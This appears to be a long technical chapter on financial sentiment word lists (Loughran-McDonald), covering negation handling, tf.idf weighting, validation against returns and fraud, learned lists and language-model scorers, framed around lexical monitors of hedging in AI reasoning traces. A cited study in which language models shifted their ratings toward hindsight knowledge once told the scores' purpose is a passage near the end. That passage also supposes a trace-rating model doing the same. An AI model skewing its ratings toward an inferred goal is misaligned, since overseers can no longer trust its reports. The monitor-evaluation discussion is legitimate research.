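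The modal lists have only 19 and 27 words, so the argument about avoidance doesn't apply to them. It doesn't apply to most lists of hedges either, because English has a limited number of common ways to say "maybe". Accounting rules also make words on the negative list harder to avoid, because companies must disclose losses. No similar rule makes a model write "not sure" in its reasoning trace when it is likely to be wrong.

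### Negation

To handle negation, Loughran and McDonald don't count a positive word if "no", "not", "none", "neither", "never" or "nobody" appears within the three words before it. They apply this rule only to the positive list, because companies rarely phrase good news as a negated negative, such as "not terrible earnings". Some negative words also keep their force when the sentence cancels them. For example, a person "whose felony conviction was overturned" still sounds worse than one with no conviction.

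Small changes in the rule can change the count. The rule catches the negation in "The new plant is not yet as profitable as the old one", because "not" is three words before "profitable". If the manager writes "not yet quite as profitable", "not" is four words away and the sentence counts as positive. McDonald's notes for a later version of the program, *Stage Two Parsing for the LoughranMcDonald_MasterDictionary*, set the distance at four words instead of three. Either distance would also wrongly cancel the positive word in "The plant is not only profitable but growing".

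Any such rule will miss much negation. Loughran and McDonald quote an SEC official who said that a "check the box" approach to compliance "is not enough". "Compliance" is a positive word, but the "not" comes after it, and the rule checks only the words before a positive word. They also cite a passage with no negating words, from General Motors' report for 2007, which mentioned the global car industry's "strong sales and revenue growth" before revealing that GM had lost $38.7 billion.

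The reason for ignoring negated negative words may not extend to uncertainty words. A company may well write "We do not depend on any single customer", and the program will count "depend" as a sign of uncertainty.

Reasoning traces pose another problem because many common expressions of doubt are negations. In "I'm not sure", neither "not" nor "sure" expresses doubt alone. The finance lists contain only single words, so they cannot include the phrase, and adding "sure" to a list of confident words would make the program count "not sure" as confidence. A list of hedge markers therefore has to include phrases, and the program has to look for the longest ones first, so that it matches "not sure" before "sure".

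### Weighting words by rarity

Instead of counting every match equally, term weighting, or tf.idf (term frequency-inverse document frequency), gives each word a weight in each document:

w(i, j) = [(1 + log tf(i, j)) / (1 + log a(j))] × log(N / df(i))

The weight is 0 if the word does not occur in the document. The symbols have these meanings:

- w(i, j) is the weight of word i in filing j.
- tf(i, j) is the number of times word i occurs in filing j.
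- a(j) is the average word count in filing j, usually understood as the average number of times each different word in the filing occurs.
- N is the number of filings in the collection.
- df(i) is the number of filings that contain word i at least once.
- log is the natural logarithm.

The score for a filing is the sum of the weights of all listed words in it. The first logarithm reduces the effect of repetition, so doubling a word's count from 36 to 72 increases the top of the fraction by only 15%. The bottom of the fraction adjusts for length, because words repeat more in long documents. The last factor is larger for rarer words and zero for a word that appears in every filing.

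Loughran and McDonald illustrate the rule with "loss", whose 1.79 million uses work out at about 36 per filing, and "aggravates", which occurs only ten times in all 50,115 filings. Suppose one filing contains "loss" 36 times and "aggravates" once, that 90% of filings contain "loss", and that the ten uses of "aggravates" are in ten different filings. The length term is the same for both words, so it can be left out of the comparison:

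| Word | Times in the filing | 1 + log tf | log(N / df) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| loss | 36 | 4.58 | 0.105 | 0.48 |
| aggravates | 1 | 1 | 8.52 | 8.5 |

In a plain count, 36 uses of "loss" add 36 times as much to the score as one use of "aggravates", but with weighting, the single "aggravates" adds almost 18 times as much as all 36 uses of "loss".

Giving rare words more weight helps if the common words are mostly noise, as they were in the Harvard list. It also makes intuitive sense, because an investor learns little about a company from a word every company uses. But "aggravates" isn't necessarily a worse sign than "loss" just because it is rarer. A lawyer's stock phrase or a quotation can put a rare word into a filing, and that word then dominates the score. Weighting also makes omissions from the list matter more. Leaving out a rare word like "tumble" hardly affects a plain count,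 but in a weighted score the word would have one of the largest weights.

Listing each form of a word separately makes this worse. The program gives "aggravate", "aggravated" and "aggravates" separate weights, with the largest going to the rarest form, even though they differ only in grammar. Stemming would avoid this by pooling the forms, but it introduces other errors.

The biggest risk in weighting an uncertainty list is removing the hedges. Nearly every 10-K probably contains "may" and "could", so these words get weights close to zero, and the score comes mostly from rarer words. The same could happen with reasoning traces. Pandey and colleagues found at least one hedge marker in 82% of the full traces they scored. If a program treated all those markers as a single word, that word's rarity factor would be only 0.2. A trace with 50 hedges would then score only about five times as high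 as a trace with one, before any adjustment for length.

The weights of common words are also sensitive to the choice of documents. If 80% of filings contained "loss" instead of 90%, its weight would double. A lexical monitor that uses this formula should therefore calculate df once, on a fixed set of traces, and keep those values. Otherwise the score of an old trace will change whenever someone adds new ones.

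### Comparing with a baseline

A score can also measure how unusual a document is for its kind. Loughran and McDonald tried this by taking a filing's share of negative words, subtracting the previous year's average for the company's industry, and dividing by that industry's standard deviation. A result of 1 means the filing is one standard deviation more negative than its industry's average the year before.

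Subtracting the industry average should reduce the effect of words like "mine", which raise the average for the whole industry, but it didn't improve the results. The finance list's relationship with returns around the filing date had a t-statistic of −2.16, compared with −2.64 for the plain share, and the Harvard list's was still not significant. Loughran and McDonald attribute this to random variation in how often companies use common words, which makes up much of what remains after the subtraction.

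The idea may still be worth trying on reasoning traces. The natural baseline would be the model's usual rate of hedging on similar questions, and subtracting it would at least adjust for some models hedging much more than others.

### Maintaining the lists

Loughran and McDonald update the lists about every two years. The University of Notre Dame's *Loughran-McDonald Master Dictionary w/ Sentiment Word Lists* (2024) covers text up to 2023 and includes words from earnings calls as well as 10-Ks. It has a seventh category, "constraining", with words like "required" and "obligations" that suggest a company has limited room to act. For each word, the file gives the total number of uses and the number of documents that contain it (the df in the weighting formula).

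The file also records changes to the lists. Each category has a column that shows the year a word was added. If the word was later removed, the column instead shows the year of removal, with a minus sign in front. The record is incomplete because it doesn't show when removed words were added.

McDonald's working notes show how maintaining a word list by hand can go wrong. He removed "casualty" from his working version in October 2012 but did not remove "casualties" until April 2013, more than six months later. He gives no reason for removing them, but insurers constantly write about "property and casualty" coverage, so the words may have been another sign of a company's industry.

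Two studies that used the Loughran-McDonald lists may have used different words, because the lists have changed. The uncertainty list grew from 285 words in 2011 to 297 in the 2014 version, and the litigious list grew from 731 to 903. Copies can also contain errors. The text-analysis package quanteda includes the 2014 version, and its documentation page, *Loughran and McDonald Sentiment Word Lists*, shows 68 strong modal words and no weak ones, where the original paper has 19 and 27. Anyone who used that copy to count weak modals would get zero for every document. The error may have arisen from a format like that of another copy, *Loughran and McDonald Sentiment Master Dictionary*, which marks strong, moderate and weak modals as 1, 2 and 3 in a single category. A program that treated every number as "strong" would merge all three.

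A test on a few sentences with known counts would have caught this error. It would be sensible to run such a test whenever a list changes, and to store the list's version with every score. If the monitor raises more alarms after an update, its operator can then rescore the old traces with the new list to find out whether the model's wording has changed or only the list has.

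## Testing the finance lists against returns, volatility and fraud

A carefully built word list can still be useless, so Loughran and McDonald compared their lists' scores with events outside the text: how a company's shares moved when it filed its 10-K, how heavily investors traded them, how volatile they were over the next year, and whether the company ran into accounting trouble.

### The design

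The main outcome is the excess return, which is the return on a company's shares over four trading days, starting on the filing date, minus the return on the US stock market over the same days. Loughran and McDonald chose four days because earlier research had found that prices keep reacting to a 10-K until the third day after filing. For each word list, they estimated an equation of this form:

excess return = a + b × (share of listed words) + c × (control variables) + error

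The coefficient b is the result of interest. The controls are needed because factors such as a company's size may affect both how its managers write and how its shares react to news. Besides size, Loughran and McDonald controlled for the ratio of book value to market value (a measure of how highly investors value a company relative to its accounts), share turnover, recent share performance, the proportion of shares that institutions own, Nasdaq listing and industry.

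Shares tend to move together, so 50,115 filings provide less evidence than 50,115 independent observations would. Loughran and McDonald therefore ran the regression separately for each of 60 quarters and averaged the coefficients. A large t-statistic in their results means the relationship was fairly consistent from quarter to quarter.

The sample excludes more than half of the original 121,217 annual reports. The exclusions include 44,822 reports that could not be matched to share-price records, many of them from partnerships and trusts, and another 8,281 from companies whose shares cost less than $3. The price filter avoids distortions in the returns of very cheap shares, but it probably also removes many companies in serious trouble, where uncertain wording might matter most.

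### Returns, trading volume and volatility

These results use the simple share of listed words as the score. The second column shows the change in the four-day return, in percentage points, when a filing's score is one standard deviation higher. The other columns give t-statistics.

| List | Return change per standard deviation | Return (t) | Trading volume (t) | Volatility over the next year (t) |
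|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | −0.13 | −4.13 | 0.48 | 8.34 |
| Negative | −0.11 | −2.64 | 3.11 | 12.59 |
| Weak modal | −0.13 | −2.43 | 0.74 | 8.58 |
| Strong modal | −0.16 | −3.82 | 1.67 | 12.32 |
| Positive | −0.05 | −1.18 | −0.20 | 3.47 |
| Litigious | 0.05 | 1.17 | 0.02 | −0.23 |
| Harvard negative | −0.06 | −1.35 | 2.02 | 8.59 |

The uncertainty list has the largest t-statistic for returns. Its coefficient of −42.0 is hard to interpret directly because it compares a report made up entirely of uncertainty words with one that has none. A realistic difference is one standard deviation, or 0.32% of the words, which is 64 extra uncertainty words in a report of 20,000. That difference is associated with a return about 0.13 percentage points lower (0.0032 × −42.0).

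The four-day return has a standard deviation of 6.82 percentage points, or $682 on a $10,000 holding. That is about 50 times the loss that goes with one standard deviation more uncertainty words, which is about $13 on the same holding. Suppose two companies are alike except that one uses a standard deviation more uncertainty words. If returns follow a bell curve, that company will have the lower return only about 50.6% of the time.

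The regressions for the negative lists, which use the same controls, explained about 2.5% of the variation in returns (R-squared), with the controls included. The uncertainty words can account for only about 0.04% of the variation, because their effect is 0.13 points against a standard deviation of 6.82.

Loughran and McDonald also checked whether an investor could have made money using the negative lists. Each June from 1997, they sorted companies by the negative words in the previous year's 10-K and calculated the return from buying the fifth with the fewest and betting against the fifth with the most. After they adjusted for common sources of share returns, the return over the next 12 months was positive but not statistically significant for either the finance or the Harvard list.

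The uncertainty list did better at predicting volatility, with a t-statistic of 8.34. Loughran and McDonald measured volatility from day 6 to day 252 after filing and removed movements the company shared with the wider market. More uncertainty words went with larger swings, as expected if the list works. But a list can evidently pass this test without containing the right words. The Harvard list did slightly better (8.59), even though almost three-quarters of its matches in 10-Ks are errors, and positive words also predicted volatility.

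Part of the explanation may be that volatile companies tend to stay volatile. A small drug developer is likely to write about uncertain trials and have volatile shares every year. Loughran and McDonald's controls did not include past volatility, so a list could predict volatility just by identifying such companies. Theil and colleagues controlled for past volatility in a similar test on 76,991 10-Ks, using weighted scores and a shorter period, the four to five weeks after filing. The uncertainty list still predicted volatility, but with a t-statistic of only 2.28. When the score was one standard deviation higher, volatility was 0.016 standard deviations higher.

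Strong modal words such as "must" and "always" went with lower returns and higher volatility, and so did weak ones such as "could" and "might". The two lists should predict opposite things if strong modals express confidence and weak ones express doubt. Strong modals in a 10-K may be a poor measure of confidence. All these lists may also partly measure something else, such as how much of a report the company devotes to risks and obligations.

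### Accusations of fraud and weak controls

Detecting accounting trouble is a harder test, and closer to what an AI developer would want from a misconduct monitor. Loughran and McDonald counted a 10-K as a fraud case if shareholders filed a lawsuit alleging accounting fraud within a year of the filing, or if the company filed it during the period of the alleged fraud. This gave 585 cases among 35,992 filings, or 1.6%. They also looked at 17,143 filings from 2001 to 2005. In 708 cases (4.1%), the company disclosed a material weakness in its accounting controls within 18 months.

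They used logistic regression, which estimates how a predictor changes the odds of an event. The results come with z-statistics, which readers can interpret like t-statistics:

| List | Fraud, simple share | Fraud, weighted | Weak controls, simple share | Weak controls, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | 1.42 | 2.43 | −0.61 | 2.97 |
| Negative | 1.20 | 2.85 | 3.95 | 5.10 |
| Weak modal | −1.94 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 1.65 |
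| Strong modal | 0.03 | 1.11 | 3.50 | 3.63 |

With simple shares, the uncertainty list was not significantly related to either problem. The estimated effect on fraud was also small. A one-standard-deviation rise in uncertainty words would increase the odds by about 6%, raising the probability from 1.6% to 1.7%. With term weighting (tf.idf), both results became significant.

Companies accused of fraud used fewer weak modal words, such as "could" and "might", than other companies, but the difference just misses significance. Loughran and McDonald acknowledge that they had no clear prediction for fraud, since managers should use more negative words if they admit to problems and fewer if they hide them. The researchers could have explained either direction afterwards, so a significant result is less convincing than one whose direction they had predicted.

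Lawsuits are only accusations, and managers who expect to be sued may use more uncertainty words whether or not they have done anything wrong. Huang and colleagues found that companies write more cautiously in industries where lawsuits are common, but the fraud regressions control for only five broad industries, compared with 48 in the return regressions, because there were so few cases.

Loughran and McDonald also didn't test whether the scores could identify fraud in filings that they had not used to estimate the equation. Hoberg and Lewis later did this with a different method, which Loughran and McDonald describe in their 2020 review. Hoberg and Lewis learned the vocabulary of companies accused by the SEC from filings for 1997 to 2001, and found that it helped to predict misstatements from 2002 to 2010. Some of the clues were omissions, which a list of uncertainty words can't detect.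 For example, in the section where managers discuss results, the accused companies tended to say less about the chief executive's part in the company's plans.

### How far the results depend on choices

Weighting shifts the score from common hedges like "may" and "could" to rarer words. The uncertainty list's relationship with returns is nearly the same whether or not the words are weighted (t-statistics of −4.13 and −4.04), which suggests that it does not depend on a few words or on the formula. The list's relationship with fraud appears only with weighting, so if it is real, it comes from the rarer words and not from common hedges.

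Loughran and McDonald ran 42 regressions for returns, volume and volatility and 28 for fraud and weak controls. If no list were related to any outcome, about three or four of these 70 would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. 40 did, so chance cannot explain the general pattern, though it could explain individual results. A simple correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which raises the required t-statistic from about 2 to about 3.5. The uncertainty list's results for returns and volatility pass this stricter threshold, but its weighted results for fraud (t = 2.43) and weak controls (t = 2.97) do not. The correction is probably too strict, because the lists share many words and so the tests are not independent. Even so, the fraud result needs replication before anyone relies on it.

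The choice of a four-day period also matters, at least for the negative lists. When Loughran and McDonald shortened it to three days, only the weighted scores remained significant, and with two days nothing was significant. They defend the longer period on the grounds that a filing may not reach the public immediately and that people need time to read 20,000 words. This is reasonable, and their check shows that prices were still moving unusually on the fourth day. But prices moved most on the first three days, so a result that depends on the fourth is fragile. They don't report results over shorter periods for the uncertainty list.

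Counting negative words only in Management's Discussion and Analysis also changed the result. The t-statistic for the finance list fell from −2.64 to −0.68, even though tone might be expected to be most revealing in that section. The sample was about a quarter smaller, which may account for some of the drop.

The filings also date from 1994 to 2008, and the associations of words can change. *The Effects of Sentiment Evolution in Financial Texts* reports that the finance list's negative words have become less negative in annual reports over time. But the link between uncertainty words and returns has newer support. In *Huge If True*, Graeber, Roth and colleagues (2026) studied 147,181 earnings announcements from a sample that runs to 2023 and scored each company's most recent annual or quarterly report. A one-standard-deviation rise in uncertainty words went with a five-day return that was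 0.20 percentage points lower, even after they controlled for past volatility. They used a different event and a slightly different period, so the relationship does not seem to depend on the original four days after a 10-K filing.

Even a solid relationship between tone and returns does not show that the words moved the share price. A 10-K also contains new accounting figures, and Loughran and McDonald caution that tone may reflect those figures or other information that investors receive at the same time. The score can still be useful as a warning, whatever causes the relationship, as long as it continues to hold.

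### When managers write the text

The same words can predict opposite outcomes depending on who writes them. In 2008 Tetlock, Saar-Tsechansky and Macskassy found that when news stories about a company contained more negative words, its next quarterly earnings tended to be worse than analysts expected. Loughran and McDonald repeated the test with 28,679 10-Ks and found that more negative words went with better earnings surprises in the following three months. The t-statistic was 2.41 for the finance list and 2.58 for the Harvard list, and weighting the words did not change the direction of the relationship.

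Their explanation is that managers may use negative language to lower expectations. An earnings surprise is the difference between what a company earns and what analysts forecast, so a negative report can improve the surprise by lowering forecasts, even if earnings stay the same. Journalists have no comparable reason to lower expectations.

The effect is tiny. An increase of one standard deviation in negative words went with a surprise larger by about 0.015% of the share price, or less than a cent on a $50 share. The direction matters more than the size, because anyone who expected 10-Ks to show the same sign as the newspaper study would have predicted the opposite of what happened.

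But managers may not have intended this. Negative words were also slightly more common after a bad quarter, as one would expect from honest reporting. If analysts cut their forecasts too far after bad news, the next surprise would tend to be positive, whatever the managers wanted. The regression controls for recent changes in analysts' forecasts, which should reduce this problem but may not remove it. The studies also differ in timing. The news stories appeared in the days before the earnings announcement, while the 10-Ks came out up to three months before it.

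Other evidence suggests that investors should not take managers' tone at face value. Loughran and McDonald's review describes a monthly index of managers' sentiment that Jiang, Lee, Martin and Zhou built by applying the finance lists to company reports and earnings calls. When managers sounded more positive, the stock market tended to do worse afterwards. The index also rose with overinvestment, so managers may have been sincerely too optimistic rather than trying to mislead investors.

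For AI reasoning, this is another reason to test full traces and thought summaries separately, since a second model often writes the summary.

### Predicting an outcome and measuring a concept

All these tests check whether a score forecasts an outcome (predictive validity), but they do not establish that it measures the concept it is named after (construct validity). For example, a count of the word "biotechnology" would probably predict volatile shares too, even though it does not measure uncertainty.

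Loughran and McDonald themselves make this criticism of readability scores, which rate a text by features such as sentence length. Many studies use the scores to predict how investors react to a report, but Loughran and McDonald argue that researchers have not established what the scores measure, and that the company's complexity is more relevant. The question of what is being measured also applies to their uncertainty list. *Disclosed Human-Capital Disruption and Firm-Specific Risk* (2026) recommends answering it with several kinds of evidence, including the content of the texts, comparisons between groups known to differ, alternative measures, and external outcomes.

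Theil and colleagues found that the list identified about half of the sentences that people had labeled uncertain. In their volatility regressions, the best predictor was an automatically expanded list of 4,170 words, which included "certainly" because it appears in similar contexts to "probably". After an expert removed words that didn't seem to express uncertainty, the expanded list was slightly better at identifying uncertain sentences, but its effect on volatility fell from 0.034 to 0.020 standard deviations. Some of its predictive power may therefore have come from words that have little to do with uncertainty. Theil and colleagues suggest instead that the expert was too strict and removed useful words.

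The uncertainty list may also partly measure pessimism, since the people who rated words for Barbaglia and colleagues gave negative scores to words that express uncertainty. When uncertain reports go with low returns, investors could be reacting to doubt or simply to bad news. Loughran and McDonald tested the two lists separately, so their results don't show which.

Speculative language is closely related to uncertain language but can predict the opposite outcome. In *Speculative and Informative*, Cookson, Moon and Noh (2021) built a list of speculative expressions from 433 Wikipedia sentences that editors had marked as vague or unverifiable. Companies that used more of these expressions in their 10-Ks also used more words from the uncertainty list. Yet speculative wording was followed by higher returns over the next ten weeks, more share purchases by company insiders and better earnings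 surprises.

Cookson and colleagues found that the expressions often appeared near terms like "clinical trial" and "product candidate". They conclude that managers use speculative language for promising plans that are still too uncertain to state firmly. The periods differ, so the result doesn't directly contradict the lower returns in the four days after filing. But it suggests that doubt about a possible success and doubt about a possible loss should be scored separately. One problem with the new list is that its most frequent entry in 10-Ks is "other", which often comes from accounting items like "other comprehensive income". Leaving it out did not change the findings.

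Graeber and colleagues also compared the uncertainty list with a measure that does not depend on words, an estimate of how hard a company is to value. The estimate is the gap between two valuations based on the company's accounts, one using a low set of market valuations from the same industry and the other using a high set. The correlation between this gap and the list's scores was only 0.09, which suggests that the two do not measure the same kind of uncertainty.

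When a company's earnings were close to the forecast, its share price reacted more strongly to small differences if the company was hard to value or if its reports contained many uncertainty words. Graeber and colleagues had predicted this pattern. They had also predicted a weaker reaction to earnings news overall, but only the valuation measure showed this. They treat the low correlation between the two measures as an advantage because it makes the word list a largely independent check. The list seems to detect something related to how hard a company is to value, but it is a poor substitute for measuring that difficulty directly.

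Word lists agree better with other measures when they are applied to a whole economy. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) describes an uncertainty index that staff at the Reserve Bank of Australia built from their notes of meetings with companies. Experts cut the Loughran-McDonald uncertainty list to words common in the notes, then added similar words with the help of software, for a total of 83 terms. The index rose during the global financial crisis, around Australia's 2010 hung parliament and early in the pandemic. It correlated at about 0.4 with two other indices of economic uncertainty and at about 0.25 with expected volatility in the Australian stock market.

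Part of this agreement may come from similar methods, because one of the two indices counts newspaper articles that contain words like "uncertain" and the other draws partly on newspaper text. The lower correlation with market volatility is a more independent check. Averaging over many companies probably also helps, as averaging over a month of news did.

A more direct test compares groups that should differ in uncertainty. Some companies announce their earnings before their audits are finished, when the figures are less reliable. Seavey, Snow and Whitworth studied announcements from 2004 to 2020 and found that these early ones used more uncertain language. Among the early announcements, those with the most uncertain language came furthest ahead of the audit's completion. The wording varied with how much managers could know, which is closer to what a measure of uncertainty should capture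 than a later change in the share price. Someone testing a hedge list on AI reasoning could similarly remove necessary facts from a set of questions and check whether the model hedges more.

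## Word lists compared with learned dictionaries and language models

Even a list that passes such tests may be worse than another method. Researchers have used share prices to choose the words, used software to extend or re-sort existing lists, and, more recently, used language models to score the text directly.

### Letting share prices choose the words

Jegadeesh and Wu used price reactions to weight words that were already on a list. García, Hu and Rohrer (2022), in *The colour of finance words*, also used price reactions to choose the words. They studied transcripts of 85,530 earnings calls held by 3,229 companies between 2005 and 2020. They preferred calls to 10-Ks because share prices move more than twice as much as usual on the day of a call, which makes it easier to detect a word's connection with the price.

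They began with the 16,384 most frequent words and used multinomial inverse regression to estimate how each word's frequency in a call varied with the company's excess return over the four days around the call. A penalty set weak relationships to zero, so each word was classified as positive, negative or neutral without anyone judging its meaning.

This approach risks overfitting, or mistaking coincidences in one set of data for lasting patterns. About 800 of the 16,384 words would pass a 5% significance test by chance alone. García and colleagues therefore repeated the procedure on 500 random samples of 5,000 calls each. They kept a word as positive only if the percentage of samples in which it came out positive exceeded the percentage in which it came out negative by more than 80 points, and they applied the same rule in reverse to negative words. They kept "strong", which was positive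 in all 500 samples, and dropped "restructuring", which was positive in 31% and negative in 30%.

Only 75 positive and 94 negative words passed. García and colleagues also ran the procedure on 65,536 two-word phrases with a lower cutoff of 45%, which left 381 positive and 344 negative phrases.

The 500 samples all come from the same calls, so a coincidence that lasted for the whole period could still pass. A stricter test is whether the words work in later years. García and colleagues chose words using only the calls before 2016, then scored 39,269 calls from 2016 to 2020. The last two columns show the change in the four-day return, in percentage points, when a score is one standard deviation higher:

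| Score added to the controls | R-squared | Positive score | Negative score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7% | | |
| Hand-made words only | 2.1% | 0.41 | −0.50 |
| Learned words only | 4.6% | 0.98 | −1.37 |
| Words on both lists | 5.4% | 1.25 | −1.56 |
| Learned two-word phrases | 4.5% | 1.38 | −1.36 |

The hand-made words, from the Loughran-McDonald positive and negative lists, raised R-squared by 0.4 percentage points, and the learned words raised it by 2.9. But this comparison understates the value of the hand-made lists, because the "hand-made words only" row leaves out every word that the algorithm also selected. Those shared words did best of all, although the final lists contain only 48 of them. Loughran and McDonald had therefore found many of the most informative words, but had put them on lists with more than 2,600 others that added little on earnings calls.

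None of these scores would have helped an investor trade before the call. The four-day return includes the day of the call, so the regressions measure how well the words match a price movement already under way.

### Trying the learned words on other texts

García and colleagues then learned the lists from all the calls and applied them to 76,922 10-Ks and to *Wall Street Journal* articles covering 87,198 company-days. On 10-Ks, R-squared was only about 1.3% for every list. Learned positive words were associated with slightly higher returns (0.11 percentage points per standard deviation), but learned negative words had no significant relationship with returns. Two-word phrases had the strongest associations, at 0.15 points for positive phrases and −0.16 for negative ones.

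The hand-made words did poorly on the 10-Ks they were made for. More negative words were associated with returns only 0.06 points lower, and more positive words were also associated with lower returns. García and colleagues reproduced Loughran and McDonald's results for the original years, so they attribute the weakness to later years, when share prices reacted much less to 10-K filings.

The newspaper results were clearer. An increase of one standard deviation in learned negative words was associated with a return 0.21 points lower, compared with 0.11 points lower for the hand-made words. The hand-made words still added some information when García and colleagues put all the scores in one regression.

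These tests show that words learned from speech can work in written text. They are weaker evidence that the words will work in later years, because most of the filings and articles date from the same years as the calls.

### What phrases add

"Demand" is neutral by itself, but "solid demand" is good news and "soft demand" is bad news. A single-word list can distinguish these phrases, since "solid" and "soft" are both on the learned lists. Phrases help more when a word's meaning depends on the words around it. On earnings calls, for example, "soft launch" tended to be positive and "solid tumors" negative.

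"Confident" is a more useful example for anyone building a list of hedges. Loughran and McDonald classify it as positive, but it was negative on the calls. "More confident" leaned positive, while "remain confident", which makes up about 16% of the word's uses, was strongly negative. Presumably managers are most likely to say they remain confident when listeners have a reason to doubt it.

The drawback of phrases is that each one is rare. About 8,000 words cover nearly all the text of the calls, but covering half of it takes more than 65,000 two-word phrases. "Soft demand" was negative in only about a third of the samples, below the cutoff. Overall, the phrase lists explained about as much as the single words.

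Among the phrases, "not pleased" was negative, as expected, but so were "not lost" and "not losing". This supports Loughran and McDonald's decision to count negative words even when they follow "not". García and colleagues suggest that negation is bad news on a call whatever it negates, and "not" is the most frequent word on their negative list.

### Extending and re-sorting lists with embeddings

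A word embedding is a row of numbers, often several hundred, that represents how a word is used. Software learns the numbers from the words that appear near that word in a large collection of text, so words used in similar contexts get similar numbers. Researchers can use embeddings to improve a word list without data on an outcome such as a share price.

Theil and colleagues expanded the uncertainty list to 4,170 words by adding each word's 20 nearest neighbors in embeddings trained on 124,830 10-Ks. The expanded list had about twice the original list's effect on volatility. Embeddings trained on Google News gave no improvement, so the choice of training text matters here as much as it does when people choose the words. Even with the 10-K embeddings, R-squared rose only from 47.91% to 47.96%, because past volatility and the other controls already explained most of what could be explained.

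The gain may also be short-lived. When Sedinkina and colleagues tested the expanded list against volatility over the following year instead of the first few weeks, they found no significant relationship, and the estimate had the wrong sign.

Sedinkina and colleagues re-sorted the Harvard list. They learned embeddings from 60,432 10-Ks and trained a classifier to identify Harvard's negative words from their embeddings. They then applied it to every word in the Harvard dictionary, each time using a version trained without that word's label, and kept the words it rated at least 80% likely to be negative. A word that is negative in everyday English but neutral in finance will tend to have neutral neighbors in 10-Ks, so the classifier is likely to drop it.

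The method can also add words. It added "God" to the negative list because the word mostly appears in 10-Ks as part of "act of God", close to "war" and "terrorism". "Compromise" is close to "accord" in general text but to "breaches" and "jeopardize" in 10-Ks, where it often refers to damaged security.

The re-sorted list has only 338 words. A one-standard-deviation rise in its score was associated with a four-day return 0.229 percentage points lower, compared with 0.080 for Loughran and McDonald's negative list. Its effect on volatility was more than three times as large. R-squared again barely changed (from 1.02% to 1.05% for returns). About 79% of the words were already on Loughran and McDonald's negative list. This is consistent with the earnings-call result that their list contains the right words and many unnecessary ones.

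Sedinkina and colleagues also tried adding words to the uncertainty list and removing words from it. Re-sorting cut the list from 297 words to 96. Its relationship with returns became stronger (the t-statistic went from −1.91 to −2.77), while its relationship with volatility stayed about the same. The new words the software proposed, such as "swings" and "expectation", predicted neither returns nor volatility. Removing doubtful words was therefore more useful than adding similar ones for predicting financial outcomes, although Theil and colleagues' additions did help a little in finding uncertain sentences.

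### Language models as readers

A language model can take account of word order, negation and the subject of a sentence, which a word count ignores. Bisharat and Hean (2026), in *Evaluating Financial Sentiment in the Age of AI*, compared twelve methods on 2,264 sentences from financial news that experts had unanimously labeled positive, neutral or negative. The Loughran-McDonald lists classified 64.3% correctly, barely better than the roughly 61% that calling every sentence neutral would have achieved. Qwen 2.5, a small general-purpose model with public weights, reached 92.1%, statistically indistinguishable from the 91.7% of FinBERT-Tone, a model specialized in financial text. Two other specialized models scored above 99%, but their developers had trained them on the same set of sentences.

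Word lists perform worst on single sentences, as they did in the economic news. Using only sentences with unanimous labels also leaves out the ambiguous cases that would be hardest for a language model. Still, the gap of almost 28 percentage points is too large to dismiss, and someone checking one step in a reasoning trace works with text of about this length.

The methods that interpreted text better did not predict share prices better. Bisharat and Hean also scored 221 earnings announcements from 15 large American companies. Several methods' scores were associated with earnings surprises, but none was significantly associated with the next day's return. The sample is much too small to detect effects as weak as those in the 10-K studies, so this doesn't show that the methods predict returns equally well.

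A language model's score also depends on what else is in the prompt. In *Seeing the Goal, Missing the Truth*, Cao, Jiang and Xu (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini read earnings calls by S&P 500 companies and rate each company's business sentiment from −1 to 1. They ran every call twice with almost the same prompt, but in one version they added a sentence telling the model that the score would later be used to predict the company's monthly share return.

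To see what the sentence did, they sorted companies by score each month and calculated the return from buying the top fifth and betting against the bottom fifth. They split the results at the model's knowledge cutoff in October 2023, after which its training data contained no news:

| Period | Model told the purpose | Model not told |
|---|---|---|
| Before the knowledge cutoff | 1.55% a month | 1.07% a month |
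| After the knowledge cutoff | 2.27% a month | 2.24% a month |

Telling the model the purpose seemed to improve its scores, but only for months it could have learned about in training. If the extra sentence had just made the model read more carefully, the scores should have improved after the cutoff too. Cao and colleagues conclude that the model shifted its scores towards what it had learned about later returns. They found the same pattern with Google's Gemini 2.5.

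They also had GPT-5 rate First Republic Bank for April 2023. The bank failed on May 1. When they told the model the purpose, its reasoning mentioned the failure and it gave a score of −0.55. When they didn't, it kept to the transcript and gave a score of 0.3. One case doesn't show how often this happens, but it does show how knowledge from outside the text can affect a score meant to describe the text.

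Leaving out the extra sentence does not always prevent the effect. When Cao and colleagues placed an exchange about whether sentiment scores predict returns before the neutral prompt, the effect was about as large as with the explicit statement. Telling the model to check its own score for hindsight reduced the effect by about 45%.

A similar problem could affect a model that rates reasoning traces, although Cao and colleagues did not test this. Suppose someone asks a model to rate how uncertain a trace sounds and mentions that the ratings will be used to catch wrong answers. If the model can produce the right answer itself, it may give a confident but wrong trace a high uncertainty score. This could help catch errors, but the score would no longer measure the doubt expressed in the trace.

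### The dispute over hand-made and learned lists

Loughran and McDonald accept that an algorithm can find words that predict returns better than a fixed list does, but they object that such words may not measure tone. In their experience, learned lists contain too many words that identify a company or industry that happened to have large returns, and the results are fragile on new data. They also repeat that managers will avoid the words on a short list. They want researchers who make lists by hand to be open about how they chose the words.

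García and colleagues' published phrases partly support this objection. The positive ones include "aerospace defense", "life sciences", "data centers" and "home equity", which look more like lines of business than expressions of optimism. Others, such as "congratulations great" and "great quarter", probably come mostly from analysts who have already seen the results. These phrases may match price movements well without measuring how managers describe their companies. But the regressions adjust for average differences between industries, and the words also worked in later years, so industry labels are unlikely to explain the whole improvement.

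Learned lists can also differ widely from one another. García and colleagues compared theirs with the 100 leading words that Ke, Kelly and Xiu had learned from news, and found only 12 in common. Ke and colleagues' method consistently classified "auditor" as negative. Loughran and McDonald point out that every 10-K names the company's auditor, whereas a news story that mentions one is usually bad news. So a learned list needs the same check for domain mismatch as a hand-made one.

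On transparency, García and colleagues reply that they have published the code and every word with its score, so anyone can reproduce the lists or choose a different cutoff. *FinLex*, which describes a method for generating financial word lists from embeddings, adds that an algorithm gives experts a common starting point and makes their later changes visible. This is a good answer, because both kinds of list are equally easy to inspect once published, and the selection is easier to reproduce when an algorithm makes it.

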